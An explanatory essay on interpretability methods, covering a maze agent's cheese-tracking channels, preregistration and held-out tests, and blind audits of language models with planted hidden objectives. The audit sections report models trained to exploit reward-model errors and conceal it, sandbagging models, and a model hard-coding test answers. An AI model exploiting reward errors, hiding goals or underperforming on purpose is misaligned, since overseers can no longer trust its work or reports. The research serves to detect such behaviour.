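Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour in 5,239 mazes where it came to a fork, with one path leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. They could predict the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the top-right square, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance is an odd predictor, because an efficient agent's choice would depend only on how far it has to walk.

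### Eleven channels

The team then steered the agent by subtracting a "cheese vector" from its activations halfway through the network. This vector is the difference between those activations with and without cheese in the maze. Across 100 mazes, the median probability that the agent would turn towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

The 32,768 activations in that layer form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, flicked through the channels that the subtraction affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. He and Turner then inspected all 128 by eye and picked out 11 that followed the cheese when they moved it.

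Chance is less likely to explain this result than one found by searching through a thousand unrelated channels, because the researchers could move the cheese as often as they liked and watch the bright patch follow. A stronger objection is that the channels may merely copy the bright yellow cheese from the picture, as channels in an untrained network might.

Mini and colleagues tested whether the agent used the 11 channels by replacing the channels' values with those from a second maze. If the channels carry the cheese's location, the swap should affect the agent's moves only when the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

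Another version of the test, on 30 mazes, gave weaker support. It measured the average change in the probabilities of the agent's moves over every open square:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese channels responded to the cheese's location, and the random ones didn't. But swapping the cheese channels between mazes with the cheese in the same place, which should have changed nothing, changed more than swapping random channels did. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest they may have picked unusually influential channels, which would make the random ones a poor comparison.

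### Steering by one activation

Next the team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, but it did so less reliably when the target was far from its usual route to the top right.

The published figures for this are easy to misread as success rates. Mini and colleagues took the probability of each correct step on the direct path to the target and computed

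*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

This is a typical probability per step. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they made smaller edits to all 11 channels. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete the path without a pause or wrong turn about 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent at 0.695. The agent might still arrive after a detour, so these percentages don't measure how often it got there. When a reader asked for plain success rates, Turner guessed about 50 per cent for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right, but added that he hadn't run the statistics.

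The team also removed the cheese before taking these measurements, so the measurements don't show how well the edit works when real cheese is present. Moving the actual cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any edit did, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking parts they didn't find.

### The recorded predictions

The team favoured shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent several goals, each active in certain situations. Turner later wrote that they had looked for such goals and that he thought they had found them.

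In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, explained that team members had individually recorded predictions throughout the project to limit hindsight bias and to notice when a result really surprised them. He promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, and invited readers to make their own forecasts first. He posted the questions after the first phase of experiments, so readers could make real forecasts, but the post did not preregister the team's work. He left the team's own answers for a later post, and the probabilities below are from readers who replied.

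| Question | Readers' probabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Can an edit make the agent reach the cheese 90% less often, while costing at most a quarter of its corner visits? | 50%, 66%, 70% | Probably yes, judging by its choices at forks |
| Can a probe halfway through the network locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy? | 60% to 80% | Unclear, since the published search was by eye |
| Will the team conclude that one part of the policy roughly pursues cheese and another the corner? | 60% to 85% | Yes |
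| Can the team easily steer the agent to a range of places, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing at most 0.01% of activations? | 1% to 40% | Partly: one activation is 0.003% of the layer, but the team gave no share of mazes |
| Other distances being equal, is the agent likelier to take cheese that is closer to the fork in a straight line? | 70% (one reader) | Yes for this agent, mixed for others |

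The third question is about what the team will conclude, so the team controls the answer. One reader declined to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want". The answer to the fourth depends on what counts as "easily". Recording a prediction limits hindsight bias only if the wording specifies what would make the prediction wrong.

The last question comes closest to a proper test. Before the project began, Turner had proposed checking the effect of straight-line distance, which his theory predicted. The effect appeared in the agent the team studied. In a smaller check of 13 versions of the agent, including this one, Mini and colleagues found that a longer walk made the agent less likely to take the cheese in all 13. A greater straight-line distance did so in only nine, had no effect in three, and had the opposite effect in one.

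Turner also published three forecasts about such edits, with his own probabilities. One concerned agents that play Atari games, one compared the edits with an earlier editing method, and one concerned language models. Early in 2023, after the subtraction had worked on a few mazes, he gave a 60 per cent chance that similar edits could quickly remove or change the values of language models. He cut this to 35 per cent when other edits to the maze agent failed, then raised it to 65. By October, Mini and colleagues had cited several studies that steered language models by adding vectors to their activations. Turner counts the forecast as a success, which is fair if a change in behaviour counts as a change in values. But in the experiment that made the study memorable, he had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, and in his excitement he tried it without recording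 a prediction.

### What blinding could have added

Blinding could not have hidden the candidate goals from this team, because its members had two in mind, the cheese and the corner, before they looked at any activations. They knew from Langosco and colleagues' work that the agent favoured the corner, and they knew where the cheese had been in training.

In some mazes the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the top-right corner, but settles well below that corner. The team admitted that it at first dismissed these cases as exceptions because it expected a cheese goal and a corner goal. This is only one anecdote, but it is direct evidence from interpretability of a bias that otherwise has to be inferred from psychology. Recording predictions didn't prevent the bias. A colleague who logged where each run ended, without knowing which destinations mattered, would have had no reason to call any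 run an exception.

Blinding could also have made the visual search more convincing. A program could mix the 128 channels with channels from an untrained copy of the network, and mark the true position of the cheese on half of the pictures and a false one on the rest. Someone who didn't know which channels were trained or which marks were true would judge whether the bright patch in each picture matched the mark. If she accepted as many channels from the untrained copy, the trained agent's 11 would be much weaker evidence of what it had learned, although the swaps would still show that it used them.

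The choice of measure is the most awkward case. When the team first published its results in March 2023, it gave the 30-maze comparison and remarked that an average over all squares could hide large shifts at a few important ones. The figures for forks, 40 and 11 per cent, appeared in the October paper. Looking at forks makes sense because the agent has to choose there, and a gap of 29 points over 200 mazes isn't noise. But the researchers already knew that the first measure had disappointed them. If they had picked the measure while the labels were shuffled, readers wouldn't have to wonder whether the disappointment influenced the choice.

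### A belief or a motivation?

The team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked why it couldn't simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change that belief rather than the motivation.

Steering experiments can't show whether an edit changes a belief or a desire. An agent that wants cheese will walk to a new place whether the edit changes where it "believes" the cheese is or moves a desire there. Other results favour the belief interpretation. The team first guessed that the difference between activations with and without cheese measured a general drive towards cheese. If so, adding it should have made the agent pursue cheese more strongly, but it had almost no effect. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, although in a few mazes the agent behaved differently. Mini and colleagues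 also found that a difference computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, which suggests that the difference carries information about the cheese's location.

Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a spot that depends on where the cheese is. He argued that any motivation must eventually reduce to mechanical steps that don't look like motivation. The team also thought that different channels encouraged cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Under Turner's definition, a channel that records the cheese's location and influences the agent's moves is already part of the motivation. He and the reader agree about what channel 55 does, so no experiment on it could show that the reader was right and he was wrong.

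A blinded test could settle the narrower claim that the 11 channels carry the cheese's location and that the agent acts on it. A colleague would generate 200 new mazes with forks. He would also use separate mazes to choose 11 comparison channels that, when swapped between mazes with the cheese in the same place, disturb the agent about as much as the cheese channels do. This would address the team's doubt about its random controls. For each new maze, a program would swap in each set of channels twice, once from a maze with the cheese in the same place and once from a maze with it elsewhere, and shuffle the four labels. It would also hide where the cheese was in the source mazes, because a path heading there would reveal the label.

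The analyst would choose her measure and her exclusions, freeze the code, and only then learn the labels and compute

*D* = (*C*_elsewhere − *C*_same) − (*R*_elsewhere − *R*_same)

Here *C* is the average change from swapping the cheese channels, and *R* is the average change from swapping the comparison channels. In the earlier 30-maze test, *D* was (1.26 − 0.88) − (0.54 − 0.60), or 0.44 percentage points. The team would decide beforehand how large *D* must be for the claim to pass. It would also set a limit for *C*_same and drop the stronger claim, that the channels carry only location, if *C*_same exceeded it.

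Testing belief against motivation requires a case where they predict different things. Suppose a new agent earns a reward for reaching cheese in mazes with grey walls and pays a penalty for touching it in mazes with blue walls. A channel that records where the cheese is should be active at the cheese in both, and raising an activation there should attract the agent in grey mazes and repel it in blue ones. A channel that marks where the agent is trying to go should not be active at the cheese in blue mazes, and raising an activation in it should attract the agent in both. A program could redraw every path on the same background so that the person sorting them into approach and avoidance doesn't know the wall colour. The answer would apply only to the new agent, because the original agent's training gave it no reason to know where the cheese was except to go there.

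### What the search turned up

The team tried a crude subtraction, browsed the channels it affected, and followed up whatever looked odd. This led them to channel 55, and they learned that 11 channels carry overlapping information about the cheese and that changing one number could redirect the agent. Nobody would have written any of this into an advance plan.

Some of the oddest results were asymmetries. Mini and colleagues built a second vector from the difference between a maze whose reachable path extends further up and the original maze. Adding it drew the agent towards the top-right corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the agent away. With the cheese vector, only subtraction worked. The researchers were surprised that the two effects could be combined in one run without interfering. A team that had committed to testing motivation by adding the cheese vector would have found almost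 nothing and might have dropped the method.

### From cheese to plans

Later work on trained agents has looked for representations that are harder to mistake for perception. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. The researchers reversed the order of the maze study. They first worked out what a planning agent would need to represent, such as the direction in which it will next push a box off a given square. Then they trained probes to find those concepts in the activations, and altered the activations to see whether the agent followed the changed plan.

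The picture doesn't show a future push the way it shows a piece of cheese, so a channel that merely copies the input would be a poor explanation for a successful probe. The researchers also compared their probes with probes trained on the raw picture, and their interventions changed what the agent did next. Still, a plan isn't enough to identify a goal, since an agent could push a box along the same route for more than one reason. The researchers knew what the game rewards, so the study can't show whether someone without that knowledge could have worked out the agent's goal from its internals.

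## Blind audits of models with planted objectives

A blind audit withholds from investigators the kind of knowledge that the maze and Sokoban researchers had about their agents' training. The investigators may still examine whatever the training team gives them, in any order and with any method, without choosing an analysis beforehand. They must then say what goal the team planted. They may favour an idea of their own, but the training team will tell them if it is wrong.

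### Casper's two challenges

In February 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published two small networks and asked people to work out the rule behind each one's training labels. Casper argues in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that interpretability researchers had too often picked models and tasks that suited their methods, which they couldn't do in these challenges.

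*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* examines a network that sorted handwritten digits into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could hardly have planned their search for its rule. They plotted the activations of a 200-neuron layer, saw a V shape, generated images that excite each neuron, and noticed that many of these looked like a "1" or its negative. After some trial and error, they inferred that the network compares each picture with one particular "1" and puts very similar and very dissimilar pictures in one class and the rest in the other. This rule matched the network's labels on 96.2 per cent of images. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another image that should, by their account, have the same effect, and between 93 and 94 per cent of the labels stayed the same. Casper, who had set the rule, confirmed that they had found it.

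Casper's blinding was incomplete, though. He had published the "1" as a hint, and one person found the rule just by playing with the model. Casper regrets the hint, although he is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

The other network was trained to classify pairs of whole numbers by an arbitrary formula involving roots, powers and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network computed its answers but didn't recover the formula, and they argued that the network had never learned it. Casper agreed that the network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby ones, and declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He had asked for the formula, so he relaxed the pass mark after seeing the submission, though he had good reasons. The case shows a problem with any planted answer, which is that the training team knows what it trained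 the network to do, but the network may have learned something else.

### Planting an objective in a language model

Two years later Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), reported a blind audit of a language model at the AI company Anthropic. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in imitation of human raters. Its scores contain errors, and a chatbot could learn to chase high scores even where users would dislike the result. The training team planted this objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

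1. It invented 52 errors, for example that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, however inappropriate. It then trained the model on 522,670 made-up documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them.
2. It trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, using example answers and then reinforcement learning.
3. During the reinforcement learning, it also trained the model to keep quiet about all this. When the team tried to extract a confession, the share of replies that mentioned the errors fell from about 40 per cent to 3.

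Marks and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the objective they intended by leaving five errors out of the second step. The model exploited these five in 20 per cent of the cases where it could after reading the documents, and in 45 per cent at the end of training. It also exploited new errors that it read about during a conversation. A model with 47 separate habits would have done neither, so this is good evidence that the model learned something more general. But the evidence is purely behavioural, and the model passed up more than half of its chances.

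### What the four teams found

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the trainers had instilled it. Olah and Jermyn had both defended qualitative research the year before. In this audit, Jermyn advised the trainers and Olah joined Team 2, one of the blinded teams.

The teams had about three days. After an open-ended first part, the organisers would give them one odd behaviour, a habit of ending poems with extra verses about the poem itself, and ask for its cause and for other behaviours with the same cause. To pass, a team had to attribute the habit to errors in reward models and name more than 90 per cent of the 52 errors. The times below measure how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about the fictional errors. The team could then get the full list by searching the data or asking the model.

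| Team | Access | How it made the discovery | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature about reward-model errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
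| 4 | Conversation with the model only | It didn't | 14+ | 70+ |

An investigator prefills an answer by writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Team 3 started replies with a private note in which the assistant reminds itself not to mention something, and the model sometimes continued with "reward models".

All three successful teams eventually found the made-up documents, which were roughly 450 of the 4.5 million sequences in their copy of the training data. Team 4, which had no training data, named fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours and never found the cause. The comparison between Teams 3 and 4 is the most useful because Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so its main advantage was the data. However, Team 4's members also came from outside Anthropic and may have differed in experience.

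Team 1's time is a poor measure of what sparse autoencoders can do, because Team 1 became a separate team only as a result of its quick success. The organisers had planned a single team with access to sparse autoencoders. On the first morning, one member in New York found the documents within 90 minutes, before most of the others, in California, were awake. The organisers then split the team into those who had seen the solution and those who hadn't. Before the game, a colleague with the same tools had spent nine hours on a prototype of the model and failed.

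Accidents in the set-up also helped two of the teams. Team 3 first reached the documents through a fictional name that the document-writing model had overused, and Team 2 used private notes that the trainers had forgotten to delete from 44 of about 70,000 examples. Marks and colleagues doubt that either accident decided the outcome. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' ranking.

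### What the features contributed

Team 1's investigator gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through almost 200 active features before finding one about reward-model errors. This astonished the researchers because the autoencoder seemed to have extracted concealed information from the model.

Later they tried the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. One of the made-up documents ranked twentieth. The search used a small, unrelated model, so it can't have extracted any hidden knowledge from the model under audit. The feature may have responded to the same superficial resemblance between two texts about misbehaving AI.

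In other cases, features were more useful than searching the training data. Searching with an odd chocolate recipe mostly returns other recipes, but features about reward-model errors are active while the model writes one. Two of these features were also active on more than 90 per cent of the markers that open the assistant's turn, even in ordinary conversations. When the researchers ranked features by how strongly intervening on each one changed the odd behaviour, the relevant ones came near the top. To get this result, they had to use large interventions and ignore whether the behaviour became stronger or weaker, and they aren't sure the same settings would work elsewhere.

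Marks and colleagues already knew the answer by then, and they acknowledge that a blind investigator might not have thought of their queries. They also acknowledge that they formed their hypothesis about the turn markers only after noticing a feature there. Another blinded game is therefore needed to test whether features work better than simple searches, and they call for more such games.

The behavioural methods need the same caution. In the follow-up work, the model revealed the errors in 11.4 per cent of samples when the researchers had it continue plain text about "the assistant", and in 1.2 per cent of conversations where it also wrote the user's side. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in the openly available Llama 3.3 70B, and both methods essentially stopped working after secrecy training.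 Using a sparse autoencoder that was not trained on the made-up documents, they did find a feature that became active whenever the model exploited an error. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, so an investigator who didn't know the errors might well have skipped it. The researchers did not run an auditing game, and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

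### AuditBench

One model and four teams are too few to rank tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained four models for each behaviour, combining each of two kinds of training material (example conversations or documents describing the behaviour) with either weaker or stronger training not to confess to it.

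The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain-text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with a helper | 53.2% |
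| Prefilled answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Tools that examine or change activations did worse, and their value depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. No tool added more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training.

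The averages hide some successes on individual models. The agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. With each of three other tools, it detected the bias in 14 or 15 runs. The researchers had tuned their tools on this model and 11 others, so these results are less impressive than they would be on a model not used for tuning.

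Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output contained information that would identify the planted behaviour. Tools that passed this test often didn't help the agent. The paper's term for this is the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, which look like an obvious clue to anyone who knows the answer, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never used it. Models steered towards honesty reported faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

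This gap is a reason to be wary of demonstrations by researchers who know what is inside the network. Those researchers, like the judge, only have to recognise a clue, whereas an investigator has to come up with the hypothesis. Part of the gap may be due to the agent's limitations, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it may narrow as agents improve.

### Controlling for guesses

A team that names more than 90 per cent of 52 peculiar errors hasn't done so by luck, but an agent that gets ten guesses at a single behaviour could succeed by luck. If each guess had a 4.3 per cent chance of being right and the guesses were independent, an agent would succeed in about 35.5 per cent of runs, the same rate as the agent with no extra tool. That agent clearly wasn't just guessing, since it found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. But several planted behaviours, such as flattery, are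 common faults in chatbots, so an agent that lists common faults will sometimes be right.

The researchers could estimate how often this happens by scoring each run's guesses against the 13 behaviours not planted in that model. Because the 14 behaviours are now public, they will also have to watch for future agents that have memorised the list. Such an agent could name ten of them without examining the model and be right 71 per cent of the time.

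When people choose from a fixed list of answers, their results can be compared with a known chance rate. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and his colleagues planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, each of which makes the network give a particular wrong answer. People looked at images produced by interpretability tools and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and people using the best method were right 49 per cent of the time. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) added four secret triggers, including a spoon that made the network label images as a lawn mower, and gave no options to choose from.

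*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a simpler design, in which investigators receive two similar networks and must say which one has the hidden behaviour. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five pairs right. One method, which searches for inputs that fool the networks, was right every time, but the investigators had hints from the trainers. On language models, they needed hints about the undesired behaviour to succeed. Each hint reveals some of the information that the blinding withheld, so a report of such an audit should list the hints.

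Measuring false accusations also requires clean models, and the Anthropic game had none. Its teams were told to look for "concerning" behaviours, and Team 1 took its winning sentence from that wording. A separate game concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on certain tests. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the investigators received two sandbagging models and three honest ones, and classified only one of the five correctly, when calling them all honest would have got three right.

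*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that investigators in that game had to disclose any exposure to the hidden information. They also couldn't base arguments on comparisons between the suspect models, which might have shared quirks only because the same people had trained them.

### From planted goals to natural ones

The maze agent learned to go to the corner without any document describing that goal. Anthropic trained its model on explicit descriptions of the errors it later exploited, in a separate phase late in training. Marks and colleagues warn that this probably made the objective easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues have a similar concern about AuditBench, because narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. Training a model to keep its planted goal secret may have the opposite effect, making the goal unrealistically hard to find.

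AuditBench shows how large these effects are. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 per cent of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that picked up a bad goal by accident. Trainers could get closer to the natural case by using rewards that fit several goals, as in the maze, and then running behavioural tests to find out which goal the model had learned. The answer would be less definite, since a network, like the maze agent, may not have one clear goal.

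Success on planted goals shows that a team or a method can find such goals. It doesn't verify a claim about an ordinary model. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and an audit finds it 58 per cent of the time, like the best AuditBench tool. If the audit also reports a goal in 5 per cent of clean models, the probability that a reported goal is real is

(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.56

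If it raises a false alarm in 30 per cent of clean models, the probability drops to 0.18. AuditBench can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. The 58 per cent also may not apply to goals that nobody planted.

An investigator with a good record in blind audits has earned some trust in her hunches. But if she tells a developer that a particular set of channels makes an agent seek cheese, the developer still needs that claim tested on that agent. Without a training team to tell her whether she is right, she has to check the claim against evidence she didn't use to reach it.

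## Exploring on one set of data and confirming on another

The simplest way to get such evidence is to set some data aside before exploring. A team that wants both free exploration and a protected test can work in six steps:

1. Divide the data before anyone looks at them.
2. Explore one part freely, with any method and in any order.
3. Write down the claim, the measure and the pass mark.
4. Lock the plan, the code and the held-out files.
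5. Run the test once.
6. Report every prediction, including the ones that failed.

A written pass mark stops a researcher from quietly weakening her claim. Suppose exploration suggests that deleting certain activations halves a maze agent's visits to the cheese, and she sets the pass mark at a fall of one third. If visits fall by only a tenth on the held-out mazes, the claim has failed. Without the pass mark, she could write that the activations "contribute to" cheese-seeking, and nobody would notice that she had weakened the claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, makes this argument and credits three of its most useful results to fixed pass marks. One was that a popular shortcut for estimating the effects of patching gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects late in training.

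Locking works only if outsiders can check it. Teams often publish a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives a hash for its plan, and its analysis program stops if a locked file has changed. But the team recorded the time of the lock only in its private repository. A reader with a copy of the plan can confirm that it matches the hash, but has to trust the team about the date. A public registry would let readers check the date too.

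A plan can also limit what the team may conclude from an unwelcome result. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) compares editing a model's activations with a simpler method that shifts its output scores. Its plan stated that if the simpler method did as well, the team could not claim that editing activations added anything.

Because the team runs the test only once, it has to find its mistakes beforehand. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* describes a set of pilot points reserved for this purpose. The team used them to correct an error in the design, then froze the plan again before seeing any experimental data.

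*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of why merged models fail, lists its 14 original predictions and how confident the team was in each. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. Readers can therefore check whether the team knew which predictions were less likely to hold.

### A test on sign errors

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, used this design to study a common mistake in mathematics, in which a language model working through a long calculation writes one wrong plus or minus sign and gets everything else right. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B gave the determinant of a four-by-four matrix as 323 instead of 83 because it subtracted a term it should have added. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to find the layers that produce the sign and test whether intervening there would change it.

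They studied five models on two tasks: determinants, and integration by parts, a calculus method that adds a minus sign each time it is used. They collected 1,000 cases for exploration and 2,253 held-out cases, with right and wrong answers in both sets. They used the exploration set to choose the target layers and set the pass marks. They also removed any held-out problem that repeated one from the exploration set, which for Qwen eliminated 59 of 206 wrong answers.

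For each model, they then committed the plan, the held-out cases and the list of target layers to git, which records every version of a file. They ran the held-out tests only after this. They allowed themselves to restart a run if it crashed, but not because they disliked its result.

In the main test, the model replays its own solution up to the wrong sign, and the researchers change the output **h** of the target layers:

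**h**′ = **h** − α(**h** · **d**)**d**

Here **d** is a direction of length one that separates minus from plus, and α is the dose. A dose of 1 removes a layer's push towards minus. A dose of 3, which Agarwal and colleagues used for their main results, replaces it with a push twice as strong towards plus. The sign "flips" if plus then scores higher than minus. They say the direction came from the first batch, but their formula for **d** uses only the model's weights. The direction could therefore hardly have been tailored to that batch by accident, although the choice of layers could have been.

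The table shows how many held-out errors flipped, among those where the model had written a minus:

| Model | Determinants | Integration by parts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

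Random directions of the same size flipped 1 of 923 cases across both batches, so the effect depends on the direction. But the direction represents "minus" rather than "mistake", since the same edit in Llama also flipped 74 of 76 held-out determinant answers in which the minus was correct.

Phi-4 is the reason for the paper's title. The edit flips almost none of its wrong signs, even though they emerge in the last quarter of the network at least as consistently as any other model's. Someone who knew only where the wrong signs emerge would have expected the edit to work. But Phi-4 usually scores the wrong sign far above the right one, and about 15 layers contribute to that gap. In the plan for Phi-4, the last one it froze, the team had predicted that steering would fail.

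### Reading the figures

Llama's result of 13 out of 14 is imprecise, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval from about 66 per cent to almost 100. The edit flipped 8 of 12 cases in the exploratory batch, so the result didn't shrink on new data. But with so few cases, different outcomes in one or two would change either percentage a good deal.

Many of the paper's other figures combine the two batches. Agarwal and colleagues defend this by saying they fixed the layers and the direction before scoring any held-out case. That protects the held-out batch, but the first batch had helped them choose the layers, so including it partly undoes the split. For example, they report that the edit broke all 24 of Llama's correct minus signs in integration by parts, but 23 of the 24 came from the first batch. In Gemma, the edit broke 4 of 33 correct minus signs in the first batch and 70 of 93 in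 the held-out one, so the combined rate of 59 per cent describes neither batch. They had picked the first batch's correct answers to help find layers, not at random. Their appendix lists the batches separately, so readers can look at the held-out results alone.

Each model had six predictions. The team scored 29 of the 30, and 23 passed. It had withdrawn the pass mark for the other one before taking any measurements. The count excludes Llama's 13 of 14, which belongs to a separate plan that met 11 of its 12 pass marks. One of the 23 passes is a Llama steering test that the team added after the freeze and labels exploratory. Without it, the score is 22 of 28.

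The pass marks also differed in difficulty. The prediction that signs are decided late required 40 per cent of Mistral's determinant errors to peak late in the network, compared with 80 per cent of Phi-4's. Both models passed on determinants and narrowly missed on integration by parts. Mistral's result counts as a near miss and Phi-4's as a pass, because Phi-4's plan had specified a pooled verdict. The team fixed these rules in advance, so it couldn't have changed them to suit the results, but the total of 23 combines outcomes judged by different standards.

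Four of the six shortfalls came from Gemma, and Agarwal and colleagues give conflicting accounts of that model. In one place, they say the plan fixed layers 55 and 58, and held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. In another, they say the plan fixed 58 and 60. If they switched to the better layers after seeing held-out data, Gemma's figures in the table don't come from a clean test. Both accounts give a total of 18 flips on determinants, so they probably describe the same run. The files the team released should show which layers it used.

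### Commitment without blinding

Agarwal and colleagues committed themselves in advance, but their protocol didn't blind anyone. The people running the tests could see which answers were wrong, which sign the model had written, and which runs used the real direction. They also had the held-out files before the freeze, and only their own rule kept them from testing early.

Blinding might not have added much. A program decided whether a sign had flipped by comparing two scores, which left no room for judgement. People and language models did have to judge which wrong answers were sign errors, but they did so before anyone ran the held-out interventions, so they couldn't have favoured cases that would flip, just as if they had been blinded.

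Researchers sometimes use "blind" for this kind of protection. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, call their predictions blind because they recorded them before reading the data. Recording predictions first is a useful safeguard, but a reader might think "blind" means that someone scored the results without knowing the condition. *What Does a Harness Repair?* is clearer. The team wrote the plan for its third study after seeing the results of the first two, and states that the study is not blind to the direction of the pattern it tests.

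### What to hold out

The held-out data should differ from the exploratory data in whatever way the claim is supposed to generalise. Agarwal and colleagues held out problems but not models, so they tested whether the layers they chose in Llama also matter on new problems. That is enough for the claim in their title, because one well-localised model that resists steering disproves the general rule.

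Testing more problems on the same five models wouldn't be enough to confirm the paper's further proposal, that the type of mechanism predicts whether steering will work. The paper suggests that steering is easier when layers always push towards minus than when they amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. But it classes Llama as a pure amplifier, and Llama was among the easiest models to steer. Confirming the proposal would require predicting the outcome for new models, which the paper proposes as future work.

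Li and Sreedhar held out training runs. They studied a small language model that learns to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". The model follows this rule on 94 per cent of test items at one point in training but on almost none by the end, even though the training text still contains examples that support it. To find out why, they trained many copies on altered text. Each copy started from a random seed, a number that determines its initial weights and other random parts of training.

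They used three seeds for the main study and reserved three more before training anything on them. They then trained 18 models on the reserved seeds and left them unexamined. Training these models took about 8 hours on one graphics processor, out of roughly 36 for all the training. They also ruled out adding seeds after reading a verdict, so the results couldn't influence when they stopped.

Their ledger lists 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable because the test broke down. In one experiment, they changed some of the text's "she" to "he" to destroy the rule, and the change also damaged unrelated abilities. The rule disappeared as predicted, but they didn't count this as a pass because the general damage might have caused it. They had defined in advance what would make a test unscoreable, so they couldn't use the category to excuse failures. The success rate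 is still worth computing both as 22 of 34 scored predictions and as 22 of 42 registered ones.

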